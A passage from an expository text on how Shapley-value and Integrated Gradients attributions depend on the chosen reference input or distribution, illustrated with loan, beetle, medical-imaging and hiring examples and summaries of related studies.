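The reply works, but the scores still depend on which comparisons are averaged. Half of the comparisons here are with people whom the bank also turned down, and they halve every score without explaining anything. An applicant who asks why the bank rejected them wants to know how they differ from the applicants it accepted. Merrick and Taly advise choosing relevant references deliberately. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, they would compare the work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class. The average of those comparisons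 may still be a score that no submission received, but the student might care about every comparison in it.

### Contrasts over every subset

The individual changes that go into a Shapley score can also be read as contrasts. Each one is the change from adding feature i to a set S of other features. Kumar and colleagues point out that it answers a contrastive question about why we should include i along with the features in S rather than use S alone. Model builders ask this question when they add features one at a time and keep those that help. The Shapley value averages the answers over every possible S. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this average is a sensible summary, because people find some contrasts much more meaningful than others.

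For the bank's applicant, the score of 15 for missed payments comes from four changes:

| Features already switched | Risk before | Risk after switching missed payments | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 35 | 30 | 1/3 |
| income | 15 | 45 | 30 | 1/6 |
| debt | 35 | 35 | 0 | 1/6 |
| income, debt | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1/3 |

None of the individual changes equals 15. The first row shows what would happen to the reference applicant if they missed two payments. The last row shows that the explained applicant's missed payments make no difference, given everything else about them. The score combines the effects of missed payments on different applicants, some of them hypothetical.

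The average can be defended on the grounds that the foil is still the reference applicant in every subset. The subsets are needed because the two applicants differ in three features at once, so any joint effect has to be divided among those features. The Shapley value provides a rule for dividing it, which Lipton's condition does not.

Before calculating anything, users can also narrow the answer by choosing a reference that resembles the explained input. For example, choosing the neighbour who earns $38,000 removes income from the answer. According to Miller's review, people select causes in a similar way, mainly by the difference between fact and foil.

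Covert and colleagues see a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. One counterfactual example is easy to understand, but we would need many to learn how each feature influences the model. Shapley scores summarise all of these examples, but Covert and colleagues cite a user study in which people found SHAP's charts harder to understand than simpler explanations.

These replies defend the contrastive reading of the scores as a set, but not of any single score. Together, 10, 15 and 15 are the answer to why one applicant's risk is 40 points higher than the other's. The 15 points for missed payments are only a share of that answer, and no two applicants have risks that differ by 15 points because of missed payments.

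### Necessary causes and the beetle

Kumar and colleagues also object to dividing credit at all. Their example comes from Miller's review, which cites Lipton for the view that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations, M₁ or M₂. According to the review, we should cite the temperature to explain why this beetle's wings differ from those of a beetle with normal wings, because they could not have grown long without it. Neither mutation was necessary, since the other would have had the same effect. The temperature is therefore the better explanation even if we know that M₁ was the mutation at work. Kumar and colleagues argue that this preference is fundamentally at odds with dividing credit for a prediction among the temperature and the two mutations.

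They do not calculate any scores for the beetle, but it is easy to do. Let the model output 1 if the beetle was warm and has at least one mutation, and 0 otherwise.

| Explained beetle | Reference beetle | Temperature | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm, both mutations | cool, no mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| warm, M₁ only | cool, no mutations | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| warm, M₁ only | cool, M₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
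| warm, M₁ only | warm, no mutations | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a beetle with both mutations, the scores agree with the preference for necessary causes. Temperature produces the effect in the four of six orders where at least one mutation switches before it, and its score is four times that of either mutation.

The objection is stronger for a beetle with only M₁. Temperature and M₁ then get equal scores, whereas the review says we should still prefer the temperature. But for this beetle, M₁ was just as necessary as the warmth, because without M₁ the wings would have stayed normal. The temperature stands out only when we consider long-winged beetles in general, some of which have M₂ instead.

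The example also does not specify its foil. "A beetle whose wings would not change" could be a cool beetle with the same mutation, in which case temperature explains the whole difference, or a warm beetle without the mutation, in which case M₁ does. Lipton's own Difference Condition rules out temperature in the second case because both beetles were warm. Much of what looks like a preference for necessary causes may therefore be a preference for one foil over another.

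Still, people may not think of causes as shares of a fixed total. Miller describes a measure of responsibility by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which gives a cause 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. For the beetle with both mutations, temperature gets 1, since removing it alone undoes the effect. Each mutation gets ½, since we would have to remove the other one first. The three scores add up to 2, although the effect is 1. Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado ran an experiment in which teams won or lost depending on how accurately their members counted triangles. The measure predicted people's ratings of each member's responsibility better than two rival models did.

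That experiment was about teammates, not input features, so it is indirect evidence. Necessity is also not the only thing people look for. Miller reports the philosopher James Woodward's view that people favour causes that are enough on their own, so they would prefer an explanation citing a third mutation that lengthened the wings at any temperature to one citing the temperature and M₁ together. Still, the beetle example counts against any claim that Shapley scores reproduce the explanation a person would give, though not against the weaker claim in the four-step argument, that the scores divide the difference between two outputs.

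### The asker's foil

The argument shows that the scores depend on a comparison, but not that it is the comparison the asker wanted. People tend to assume a foil without noticing, and *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns that their foil may differ from the one the explanation depends on. The paper therefore recommends stating the foil explicitly.

An attribution score can appear to mean the opposite of what it does if the reader assumes a different contrast from the one used to compute it. In an example from *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, a feature gets a negative score when the background dataset is the whole training set. The feature's value protects the applicant against rejection only in contrast with the training-set average, but a reader would conclude that it does so without qualification. The paper calls the usual choice of background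 "arbitrary" and argues that nobody can interpret the scores usefully without access to the background dataset.

Merrick and Taly want the person who receives the explanation to choose the references, but that person may not have a particular case in mind. The bank's applicant wants to know why they were rejected rather than approved. Low income matters in the comparison with the applicant who earns $55,000 but not in the one with the neighbour who earns $38,000. The bank would approve both, so the applicant's question does not determine which of them to use as the reference.

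## Single reference inputs and the search for a neutral one

If there were a neutral reference applicant, an input that carries no information, nobody would have to choose between reference applicants. The scores would then describe only the input being explained, and the explanation would need no foil.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) ask for a neutral reference with two properties. The model's output for the reference, f(r), should be close to zero, so that the scores, which add up to f(x) − f(r), nearly add up to the prediction f(x). The reference should also convey "a complete absence of signal". A low output is not enough, because a patterned image could also have an output of zero, and the scores would then partly reflect its patterns. For object recognition models, they suggest a black image, which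 contains no objects.

Lundberg and Lee describe the reference in DeepLIFT, a related method for neural networks, as a "typical uninformative background value". But DeepLIFT's inventors, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, tell users to ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", which amounts to asking for a foil.

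### Zeros, averages and masks

The most common candidate is an input of all zeros. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical reason for this choice. Each unit in a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a function g. If the network's inputs and biases are all zero and g(0) = 0, every unit outputs zero. Real networks have non-zero biases, but their output for an all-zero input is often still close to zero. Ancona and colleagues call the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary".

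This argument concerns the network's arithmetic, but zero can mean something different in the data. For the bank's model, an all-zero applicant has no income, no missed payments and no debt, which gives a risk of 15. Compared with this all-zero applicant, the explained applicant scores 0 for income, 15 for missed payments and 15 for debt. The 10 points for low income disappear because zero income is also low. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) points out that in simulations of fluid moving through porous material, setting permeability to zero turns a region into a solid barrier.

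Using the average case as the reference avoids such extremes, but the average of a yes-or-no feature is usually a fraction that no real case has. Chen and colleagues doubt that any single input can represent missing information.

In text, another candidate is the mask token, which marks the hidden words that some language models are trained to fill in. For these models, the token comes close to meaning "no information about this word". A model trained without the token won't necessarily treat it that way. Even a model trained with it makes some prediction for a sentence made entirely of masks, and the scores divide up the difference between that prediction and the one for the original sentence.

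### Why matching the reference gives a score of zero

Every single reference has a blind spot, because any feature whose value it shares with the explained input scores zero. For three features, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, write out the first feature's score in full. In the notation used here, it is

φ₁ = ⅓[f(x₁, r₂, r₃) − f(r₁, r₂, r₃)]
+ ⅙[f(x₁, x₂, r₃) − f(r₁, x₂, r₃)]
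+ ⅙[f(x₁, r₂, x₃) − f(r₁, r₂, x₃)]
+ ⅓[f(x₁, x₂, x₃) − f(r₁, x₂, x₃)].

If x₁ = r₁, every bracket is zero for any model. Integrated Gradients also gives feature 1 a score of zero in this case, because it multiplies each feature's average gradient along the path by xᵢ − rᵢ.

A score of zero can mean that the model ignores a feature, or only that the feature has the same value in the input and the reference. With a black reference, black pixels always score zero, even if they belong to the object. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the black parts of the animal get no credit. It also gives the hypothetical example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal. With an all-zero reference, the explanation of this patient's risk would give blood sugar no credit.

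The DeepLIFT paper uses an all-zero reference for handwritten digits on a black background. The blind spot is defensible there on the grounds that absent things should get no credit, but it also means that the gaps on the left side of a 3 score zero, even though they are the main difference between a 3 and an 8.

Features with only two values have the same problem. If 1 means present and 0 means absent, an absence always scores 0 against an all-zero reference. The choice of which value to code as 0 is also often arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses gender, where the prediction being explained is for a man. Gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model's predictions are the same. The all-zero reference is a man under the first coding and a woman under the second, so the two scores come from different comparisons.

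### Image references compared

Sturmfels and colleagues looked for an image reference without this blind spot. They applied Integrated Gradients to Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and considered these alternatives:

| Reference | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Fill the image with it | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move each pixel to the end of the brightness range farthest from its value | Contains a lot of information about the original |
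| Blurred image | Average each pixel with its neighbours | Favours fine detail over smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Draw each pixel at random | Some pixels match the original by chance |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the original | Some pixels match the original by chance |

The maximum-distance reference removes the blind spot but is not neutral, because it is roughly a high-contrast negative of the photograph. Averaging the scores over many noise images or training images reduces chance matches, but it requires choosing a distribution instead of an image.

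To compare the references, Sturmfels and colleagues covered the highest-scoring pixels first and measured how quickly the network's confidence in the correct class fell. Over 1,000 images, uniform noise and training images did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test covered pixels by blurring them. The test is circular because it also has to replace pixels with something, and it may be biased towards references that resemble its replacement. In a second test, which covered a box around the centre of each map, all the references did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best reference.

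### References with a neutral output

*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes defining neutrality by the model's output instead of its input. If a bank rejects everyone above a certain predicted risk, a prediction exactly at that limit gives it no reason to decide either way. The reference is an input that produces this output, so the scores explain the difference between the prediction and the decision threshold.

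Many inputs can share that output. Take the model f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁ + 20x₂, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 15. The explained input is (1, 1), with an output of 30. All three references below are neutral in this sense:

| Reference | Its output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.75) | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| (1, 0.25) | 15 | 0 | 15 |

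Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with a fairness rule. Every feature that raises the output must be at the same percentile p of its own distribution, and every feature that lowers the output must be at percentile 100 − p. If the values in this example are spread evenly, the rule gives (0.5, 0.5). They prove that such a reference exists for a one-layer network, because raising p from 0 to 100 moves the output continuously from its minimum to its maximum, crossing the threshold on the way.

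The proof applies only to continuous models. The bank's model has no output between 15 and 35, so no applicant's output is exactly at the limit of 20. For networks with several layers, the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

The tests used 100 synthetic datasets and records of credit card defaults. The neutral reference was the only one for which replacing more and more features steadily reduced the model's confidence to zero. That result is almost guaranteed, because the method chooses a reference on which the model is undecided. A harder test measured how much performance the model lost when it was retrained with the top-ranked features replaced by averages. The neutral reference did best on the credit card data, but a sample of real cases did best on the synthetic data.

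*FRInGe* (2026) applies a related idea to Integrated Gradients, defining the reference by the model's predicted probabilities instead of by a chosen input. Both proposals still explain the prediction relative to a foil. With a reference at the decision threshold, the question becomes why the applicant's risk is 45 rather than the threshold value. This is often a better question than why it is 45 rather than the risk of an applicant whose features are all zero.

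### When the disease is an absence

In medicine, the absence of a normal signal can be a sign of disease. Doctors diagnose some disorders of the esophagus from a pressure recording that lacks the waves of swallowing. The recording has low values where the waves are missing. Replacing those values with an all-zero reference barely changes the input, so the attribution method assigns them little importance.

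Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, therefore want a reference that the model does not classify as diseased, that looks like a plausible scan, and that stays close to the patient's own scan. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each scan and applied Integrated Gradients with it as the reference. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the area annotated as diseased (lower is better):

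| Reference | Gullet pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blurred scan | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Random healthy patient | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, by autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, by diffusion model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy versions helped most for the pressure recordings, where this argument predicts that zeros should do worst. They also worked better than data from a random healthy patient on all three datasets, which fits Lipton's requirement that fact and foil be largely similar. Still, even with the best reference, most of the attribution fell outside the diseased area.

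The measure also assumes that the classifier uses the same parts of the image as a doctor would. Sturmfels and colleagues warn against this assumption, using the example of a digit classifier that relied on a patch in the corner of each image, which revealed the answer. An accurate map of that model would highlight the corner, not the digit. Geiger and colleagues accept that their classifiers may use information outside the annotated areas.

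A doctor is likely to ask why the model judged this patient ill rather than healthy. A healthy version of the same scan is a well-chosen foil for that question, but it does not represent an absence of information.

### Five replacements on flood images

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, tested how much the replacement matters when a model maps floods from satellite radar images, where water usually looks dark because it returns little of the signal. They trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, on about 450 images from eleven floods. They replaced one patch at a time and measured how the predicted probability of water changed in the rest of the flooded area. A positive score means the original patch supported the prediction of water elsewhere, and a negative score means the patch counted against that prediction.

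They varied the size of the patches (8, 32 or 128 pixels across), their shape (squares or superpixels, irregular regions that follow the outlines in an image) and what replaced them:

| Replacement | Typical map |
|---|---|
| Darkest value in the radar channel | Positive almost everywhere, and higher on dry ground than on water |
| Average value of dry ground | Varies with the scene |
| One value drawn from the surrounding pixels' range | Similar to the dry-ground average, but more varied locally |
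| A patch from another image | Similar to the dry-ground average, with more contrast between water and ground |
| The same pixels, shuffled | Highest along the edges of the water |

They compared the maps by eye and with histograms of the scores, but did not summarize the disagreement in one number. Some scores changed sign between maps. In scenes with wide rivers, the dry-ground average gave water positive scores and dry ground negative ones, while shuffling did the opposite.

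Each replacement changes the image in a different way, which helps explain these results. The darkest value resembles water, so placing it on dry ground adds a false puddle. The dry-ground average removes water from a flooded patch, and shuffling keeps the brightness but destroys the shape. Each map therefore shows how the model responds to a different change, and the maps can disagree without any of them being wrong about the model.

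Even random noise was not neutral, because when Schlegel and Hänsch tried erasing regions with it, the model labelled them as water, whatever had been there before. For their accuracy test, they instead replaced water with average ground and ground with average water, starting with the regions each map ranked highest. They measured the overlap between predicted and true water on a scale from 0 to 1. With maps made using the darkest value, overlap stayed near 0.8 early in the test, so the top-ranked regions mattered little to the model. With maps made using the dry-ground average, overlap fell to roughly 0.3 after the first 10% of replacements in scenes with tiny spots of water, but fell much more slowly in several other kinds of scene.

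The size and shape of the patches also mattered. A large square over a narrow river covers the banks too, so its single score mixes the effects of both. Smaller patches and superpixels gave more precise maps, although the method takes longer to run with small patches.

No replacement was best for every scene. Schlegel and Hänsch recommend justifying the choice for the task and data, checking it, and considering it when interpreting the map. They tested one model on 44 images, so the specific patterns they found may not hold for other tasks.

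### Choices that remain once the reference is fixed

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, always faded the covered regions towards the average colour of their photographs. They varied the rest of the procedure, testing more than 300 combinations on 1,000 photographs and three image classifiers. To grade a map, they covered the image from its least important pixels to its most important, then in the opposite order. The grade is the difference in the classifier's average confidence between the two runs, in percentage points, and higher is better.

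The formula for turning outputs into scores made little difference. With thousands of randomly chosen combinations of covered regions, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two other methods all received grades between 24.0 and 25.8. The choice of combinations mattered more. SHAP's formula got 24.0 with random combinations, but only 18.8 with its usual scheme, which starts by covering almost nothing or almost everything. Dividing the image into superpixels instead of a square grid raised SHAP's average grade from 14.6 to 17.5.

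Two maps can therefore differ considerably even when they use the same reference. The study never varied the replacement, so we cannot tell from it whether the replacement matters more or less than these other choices.

### Natural neutral inputs and chosen comparisons

The case for a neutral reference is strongest when the task supplies one. A blank background is a sensible "nothing" for handwritten digits, as is a mask token for a model trained to fill in masks. Most people would accept these comparisons without being told about them. But the scores still come from a comparison, as the example of the gaps in the 3 shows.

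Loan applications, blood tests and radar images have no blank value that could serve as a neutral reference. Every possible value describes some applicant, patient or landscape, and different users may reasonably want different comparisons. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, found that tests on the model do not settle which reference to use either. They compared eight kinds of Shapley score on tables of financial and medical risk data, and had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases using the scores. An all-zero reference did best at identifying features whose removal made the model uncertain, but the reviewers found its explanations less clear than average. Neither all-zero nor average references reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate.

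Sarpong and Commey conclude that dependence on the reference is a fault only when researchers leave the reference unstated or present the scores as the only correct ones. They are right about the mathematics, but stating the reference does not make the comparison useful. If the bank said that it had compared its applicant with someone who had no income, the applicant would still not learn that their low income had added 10 points to their risk.

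## Comparing a case with a population

The bank could compare its applicant with all its past applicants, or with everyone it accepted, instead of with one chosen person. The reference is then a distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible reference input.

By Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1, a feature's score against the reference distribution D is the weighted average of its scores against the individual references. The choice of D therefore determines how much each comparison counts.

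### The mover-hiring example

Merrick and Taly show the effect of this choice with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. The output to explain is for a man who lifts well, the input (1, 1). The data contain 10% women who lift poorly, 40% men who lift poorly, 50% men who lift well, and no women who lift well.

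There are only four possible references, so we can list the scores against each one alongside its probability under three distributions:

| Reference | Score of sex | Score of lifting | Data | Independent marginals | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | ½ | ½ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
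| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The "data" column uses the applicants as they are, as Kernel SHAP does. The "independent marginals" column draws sex and lifting ability separately, as QII (Quantitative Input Influence) does. Since 90% of applicants are men and 50% lift well, the probability of drawing a man who lifts well is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The uniform distribution makes all four combinations of sex and ability equally likely, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method.

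Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the three explanations:

- **Data:** sex scores 0.10 × ½ = 0.05, and lifting scores 0.10 × ½ + 0.40 × 1 = 0.45.
- **Independent marginals:** sex scores 0.05 × ½ + 0.05 × 1 = 0.075, and lifting scores 0.05 × ½ + 0.45 × 1 = 0.475.
- **Uniform:** sex scores 0.25 × ½ + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, and lifting scores the same.

When the references come from the data, the question is why the model recommends this man when it recommends only half of the actual applicants. Most of the people it rejects are men who lift poorly, so lifting gets most of the credit. Using independent marginals changes the question slightly, by comparing him with an imaginary pool that has the same shares of men and good lifters but no link between the two. The uniform distribution compares him with a pool in which every combination is equally common. Being male and lifting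 well are then equally common, and the equal scores reflect the symmetry of the rule.

On Merrick and Taly's own contrastive reading, 0.05 and 0.45 are the correct answer to a question about this pool of applicants. Merrick and Taly still find the unequal scores unintuitive, because the model treats its two inputs alike, and they blame the input distribution. The model rejects every woman, so the 0.05 does not mean that it hardly uses sex.

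Their second toy model makes this mistake easier to see. It recommends every man and no women, so its output depends only on sex. For the same applicant, sex scores only 0.10 when the references are drawn from the data, because only 10% of them are women, and 0.50 when they are drawn from the uniform distribution. An auditor who wants to know whether being a woman is enough to lose the job should compare this applicant with a woman who lifts well. In the first model, that comparison attributes the full score of 1 to sex, but the data contain no such woman.

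Half of the references in the data are men just like the applicant, and they contribute only zeros. If we keep just the people the model rejects, one fifth are women and four fifths are men, and the scores double to 0.10 and 0.90.

### Three models trained on real data

Merrick and Taly also tested different reference distributions on three models, each an ensemble of decision trees with five features. One used records from Lending Club, an online lender, to predict whether a borrower would default. It gave a high-income borrower a default probability of 0.28, which was too high to qualify for a loan under a cut-off that accepted 15% of applications.

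| References | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The difference to explain grows by 0.09 when the references are accepted applicants, and credit score, income and debt account for 0.07 of that increase. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that these three features had nothing to do with the rejection. Recently opened accounts still have by far the highest score, so the new comparison adds to the explanation without changing its main factor.

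The choice of references mattered more for a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Merrick and Taly picked a well-educated person to whom the model gave a surprisingly low probability, about 0.06. With references drawn from the data, marital status had the largest score, −0.10, and capital gain scored −0.03. With references drawn uniformly, capital gain scored −0.79 and no other feature scored beyond ±0.04.

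Like over 90% of the people in the dataset, this person had no capital gain. Uniform sampling draws capital gains from the whole range of possible values, so almost every reference has a large one, and the average prediction rises from 0.24 to 0.82. The scores correctly explain why this person's prediction is lower than that of people with large capital gains, which few people would ask about.

The third model predicted how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. For 9 p.m. on a day in May 2012, it predicted 210, compared with an average of 151. Temperature scored 47 and the hour only 3. Yet the hour had the largest score, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the comparisons with single references. Merrick and Taly sorted the comparisons into five groups with similar scores, using k-means clustering, and the reason becomes clear:

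| Share of references | Average prediction | Score of the hour | Score of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |

The first group presumably consists mostly of late-night hours, when hardly anyone rents a bicycle, and the last mostly of busy commuting hours. Nine in the evening is a good hour for rentals compared with the first group and a bad one compared with the last, and the two effects nearly cancel.

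### Too few references, or a different question

Most software estimates the average from a sample of references, so the scores also contain sampling error. Since a score against a distribution is an average of single-reference scores, Merrick and Taly could apply the usual 95% confidence interval for an average:

φ̄ᵢ ± 1.96 × s/√N.

Here N is the number of references, φ̄ᵢ is the average of feature i's scores against them, and s is the standard deviation of those scores. When each score is estimated from randomly drawn feature orders, the formula also covers the error from sampling those orders, provided that the estimates are unbiased and the orders are independent of the references. Merrick and Taly know of no proof that Kernel SHAP's regression gives unbiased estimates when it uses only a sample of feature sets.

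With 100 references, the hour's score in the bicycle model was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, so even its sign was uncertain. With the whole test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. The interval for whether it was a working day went from −1 to 12 with 100 references to 0.6 to 2.0 with the whole test set. Because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of references, an interval ten times narrower takes about 100 times as many references. But Kernel SHAP's official software displayed a warning if the user supplied more than 100.

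A narrow interval means only that we know the average well. The hour's average score is close to zero however many references we use, but its scores in the five groups range from −247 to 140.

Drawing more references also does not reconcile explanations that compare a case with different populations. In the hiring example, 100 draws from the data would typically give sex a score of 0.05 ± 0.03, while 100 draws from the uniform distribution would give it 0.375 ± 0.08. Larger samples would narrow both intervals around their separate values. One can therefore test why two explanations disagree by drawing more references from each population. Any disagreement that remains comes from the difference between the populations.

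Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often sampling error changes the explanation a user sees. They ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained models, each time with a new random sample of 100 references. For a neural network that predicted whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on their debts, the most important feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two much smaller datasets, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96–97% of runs. The scores changed only slightly between runs, but a slight change can reorder features with similar scores.

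One remedy is to choose the 100 references so that together they resemble the full dataset. This reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. Another common remedy is to replace the data with 100 cluster centres. This made repeated runs agree closely, but the agreement was misleading because cluster centres are a different population from the original cases. For a decision tree trained on the same credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features with those obtained from the full training set. The difference exceeded a benchmark for random reshuffling in 89% of comparisons when the references were cluster centres, and in 6% when they were random samples.

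The reference distribution has been described as part of the "estimand", the quantity a calculation tries to estimate. Random samples gave noisy estimates of the intended quantity. Cluster centres gave steady estimates, but these were estimates of a different quantity. A user who judged the methods only by whether repeated runs agreed would still prefer the cluster centres.

### Starting from the foil

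Merrick and Taly turn their advice into a procedure called "formulate, approximate, explain". The first step is to formulate a contrastive question, which determines the references. For example, "Why did this application get 0.28, in contrast to the applications that were accepted?" limits the references to accepted applications. The second is to sample references from that group and approximate the scores against each one. The third is to summarise those scores with an average and its confidence interval, a few typical comparisons, or clusters.

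The choice of comparison population can change both the size and the direction of a feature's attributed effect. In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict football players' market value from their ratings in a video game, and explained its prediction for the goalkeeper Yuriy Lodygin. His rating of 82 for goalkeeping reflexes raised his predicted value considerably when he was compared with all players, most of whom are not goalkeepers, and less when he was compared with all goalkeepers. It lowered his predicted value when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers, because their reflexes are even better.

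The first and last comparisons are both correct about the model, but if Lodygin wanted to know what to improve, only the last would point to his reflexes. The first would suggest that they were already his greatest strength.

The right population can also depend on what the questioner knows. Woźnica and colleagues examined a borrower who had defaulted despite an unremarkable score from the model. The bank learns only from the default that the model missed the risk. It would then want to know why, so Woźnica and colleagues recommend comparing this borrower with other defaulters. Monthly income was the most important feature when the borrower was compared with all customers or with those who repaid. When the borrower was compared with other defaulters, late payments and the use of existing credit mattered more than income, and the attribution score for credit use changed sign.

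### Populations of similar people

Lipton required the fact and the foil to have largely similar histories, and one way to meet this requirement is to choose references that share some features with the person whose prediction is being explained. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, did this for a neural network that predicted whether people in an American health survey would die within fifteen years. A 74-year-old man's risk came mostly from his age and sex when he was compared with the general population. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more, because he was active for his age.

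They recommend clustering the data by features that people cannot change, such as age and sex, and drawing the references from the explained person's cluster. The scores then mainly reflect features the person might be able to change. To test this, they replaced the highest-ranked features with their average values for older men and measured how the predictions changed. The scores based on older men did better than those based on everyone, which is unsurprising because the test also used older men as the comparison.

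Clustering people by age and sex fixes the question before anyone computes a score, whereas Merrick and Taly cluster the scores after comparing the explained case with everyone, which can uncover questions that nobody thought to ask. In the census example, education scored −0.01 on average, but 0.08 against a group with 28% of the references, −0.15 against one with 10%, and −0.47 against one with 2%. Another group, with 55% of the references, had nearly the same prediction as the explained person, and every feature scored close to zero against it.

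After the scores are clustered, someone still has to work out what the people in each cluster have in common. The number of clusters also affects the result, and Merrick and Taly say they chose five arbitrarily.

### Counterfactual references

An applicant who wants a different decision needs to be compared with similar people who received it. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* builds this comparison population from the 100 nearest training cases that received a different decision from the model. It measures distance by converting each feature to a percentile and adding up the differences. The resulting method, Counterfactual SHAP, explains why a bank rejected an applicant when it accepted similar ones.

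According to the paper, comparing an applicant with everyone the bank accepted is not enough, because many of those people have much better finances or very different lives. A customer with a new account and no mortgage would learn little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades.

Even well-chosen references leave out something the applicant needs to know, which is whether to raise or lower a feature. A high score for a feature can mean that its value is too high or too low. Counterfactual SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature,

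τᵢ = sign(average of rᵢ over the references − xᵢ).

A value of +1 means the references have more of the feature on average, and −1 means they have less. For the bank's applicant, accepted neighbours with good records would give −1 for both missed payments and debt.

The tests used two sets of loan data and one set of wine ratings. They simulated people who changed only the few features with the highest scores, in the suggested directions, until the decision changed. The size of the change was the total number of percentiles they had to move. On all three datasets, Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than the competing explanation more often than a larger one, whether that explanation compared the case with the whole training set, everyone with the opposite outcome, or everyone with the opposite prediction.

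These results are only indirect support for the choice of references. The competing methods do not produce directions, so they were assigned directions based on each feature's overall correlation with the outcome. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may come from having directions specific to each person. The simulated people could also change any feature, and each percentile of change was treated as equally difficult, whereas a real applicant can pay off a debt but cannot become younger.

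### Weighting references by distance

Any sharp boundary around "similar" cases is somewhat arbitrary. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, instead keep every reference but give more weight to closer ones. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, replaces the ordinary average output for each set S of features kept from x with

Σₖ wₖ(S) f(z(x, r⁽ᵏ⁾, S)) / Σₖ wₖ(S), where wₖ(S) = exp(−dₖ(S)²/σ²).

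The distance dₖ(S) between x and reference r⁽ᵏ⁾ is measured only on the features outside S, which the reference supplies. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a reference at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

If σ is very large, all weights are nearly equal and the result is ordinary Kernel SHAP. As σ becomes very small, only references almost identical to x count, and every score approaches zero. For values in between, the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and the weighted average prediction in the neighbourhood. Changing σ changes only the weights, so users can try many values without running the model again. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of σ.

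In one plot, for a model of daily bicycle rentals, temperature raised the prediction for a hot day compared with all days but lowered it compared with similar days. The day's temperature was 0.82 on a scale where the median was 0.50. The data show a similar pattern, with a correlation between temperature and rentals of 0.47 over all days but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this one. In a model of Boston house prices, a high share of poorer residents lowered a home's predicted value compared with all homes but raised it compared with similar homes. The correlations were −0.76 over all homes and 0.15 among similar homes.

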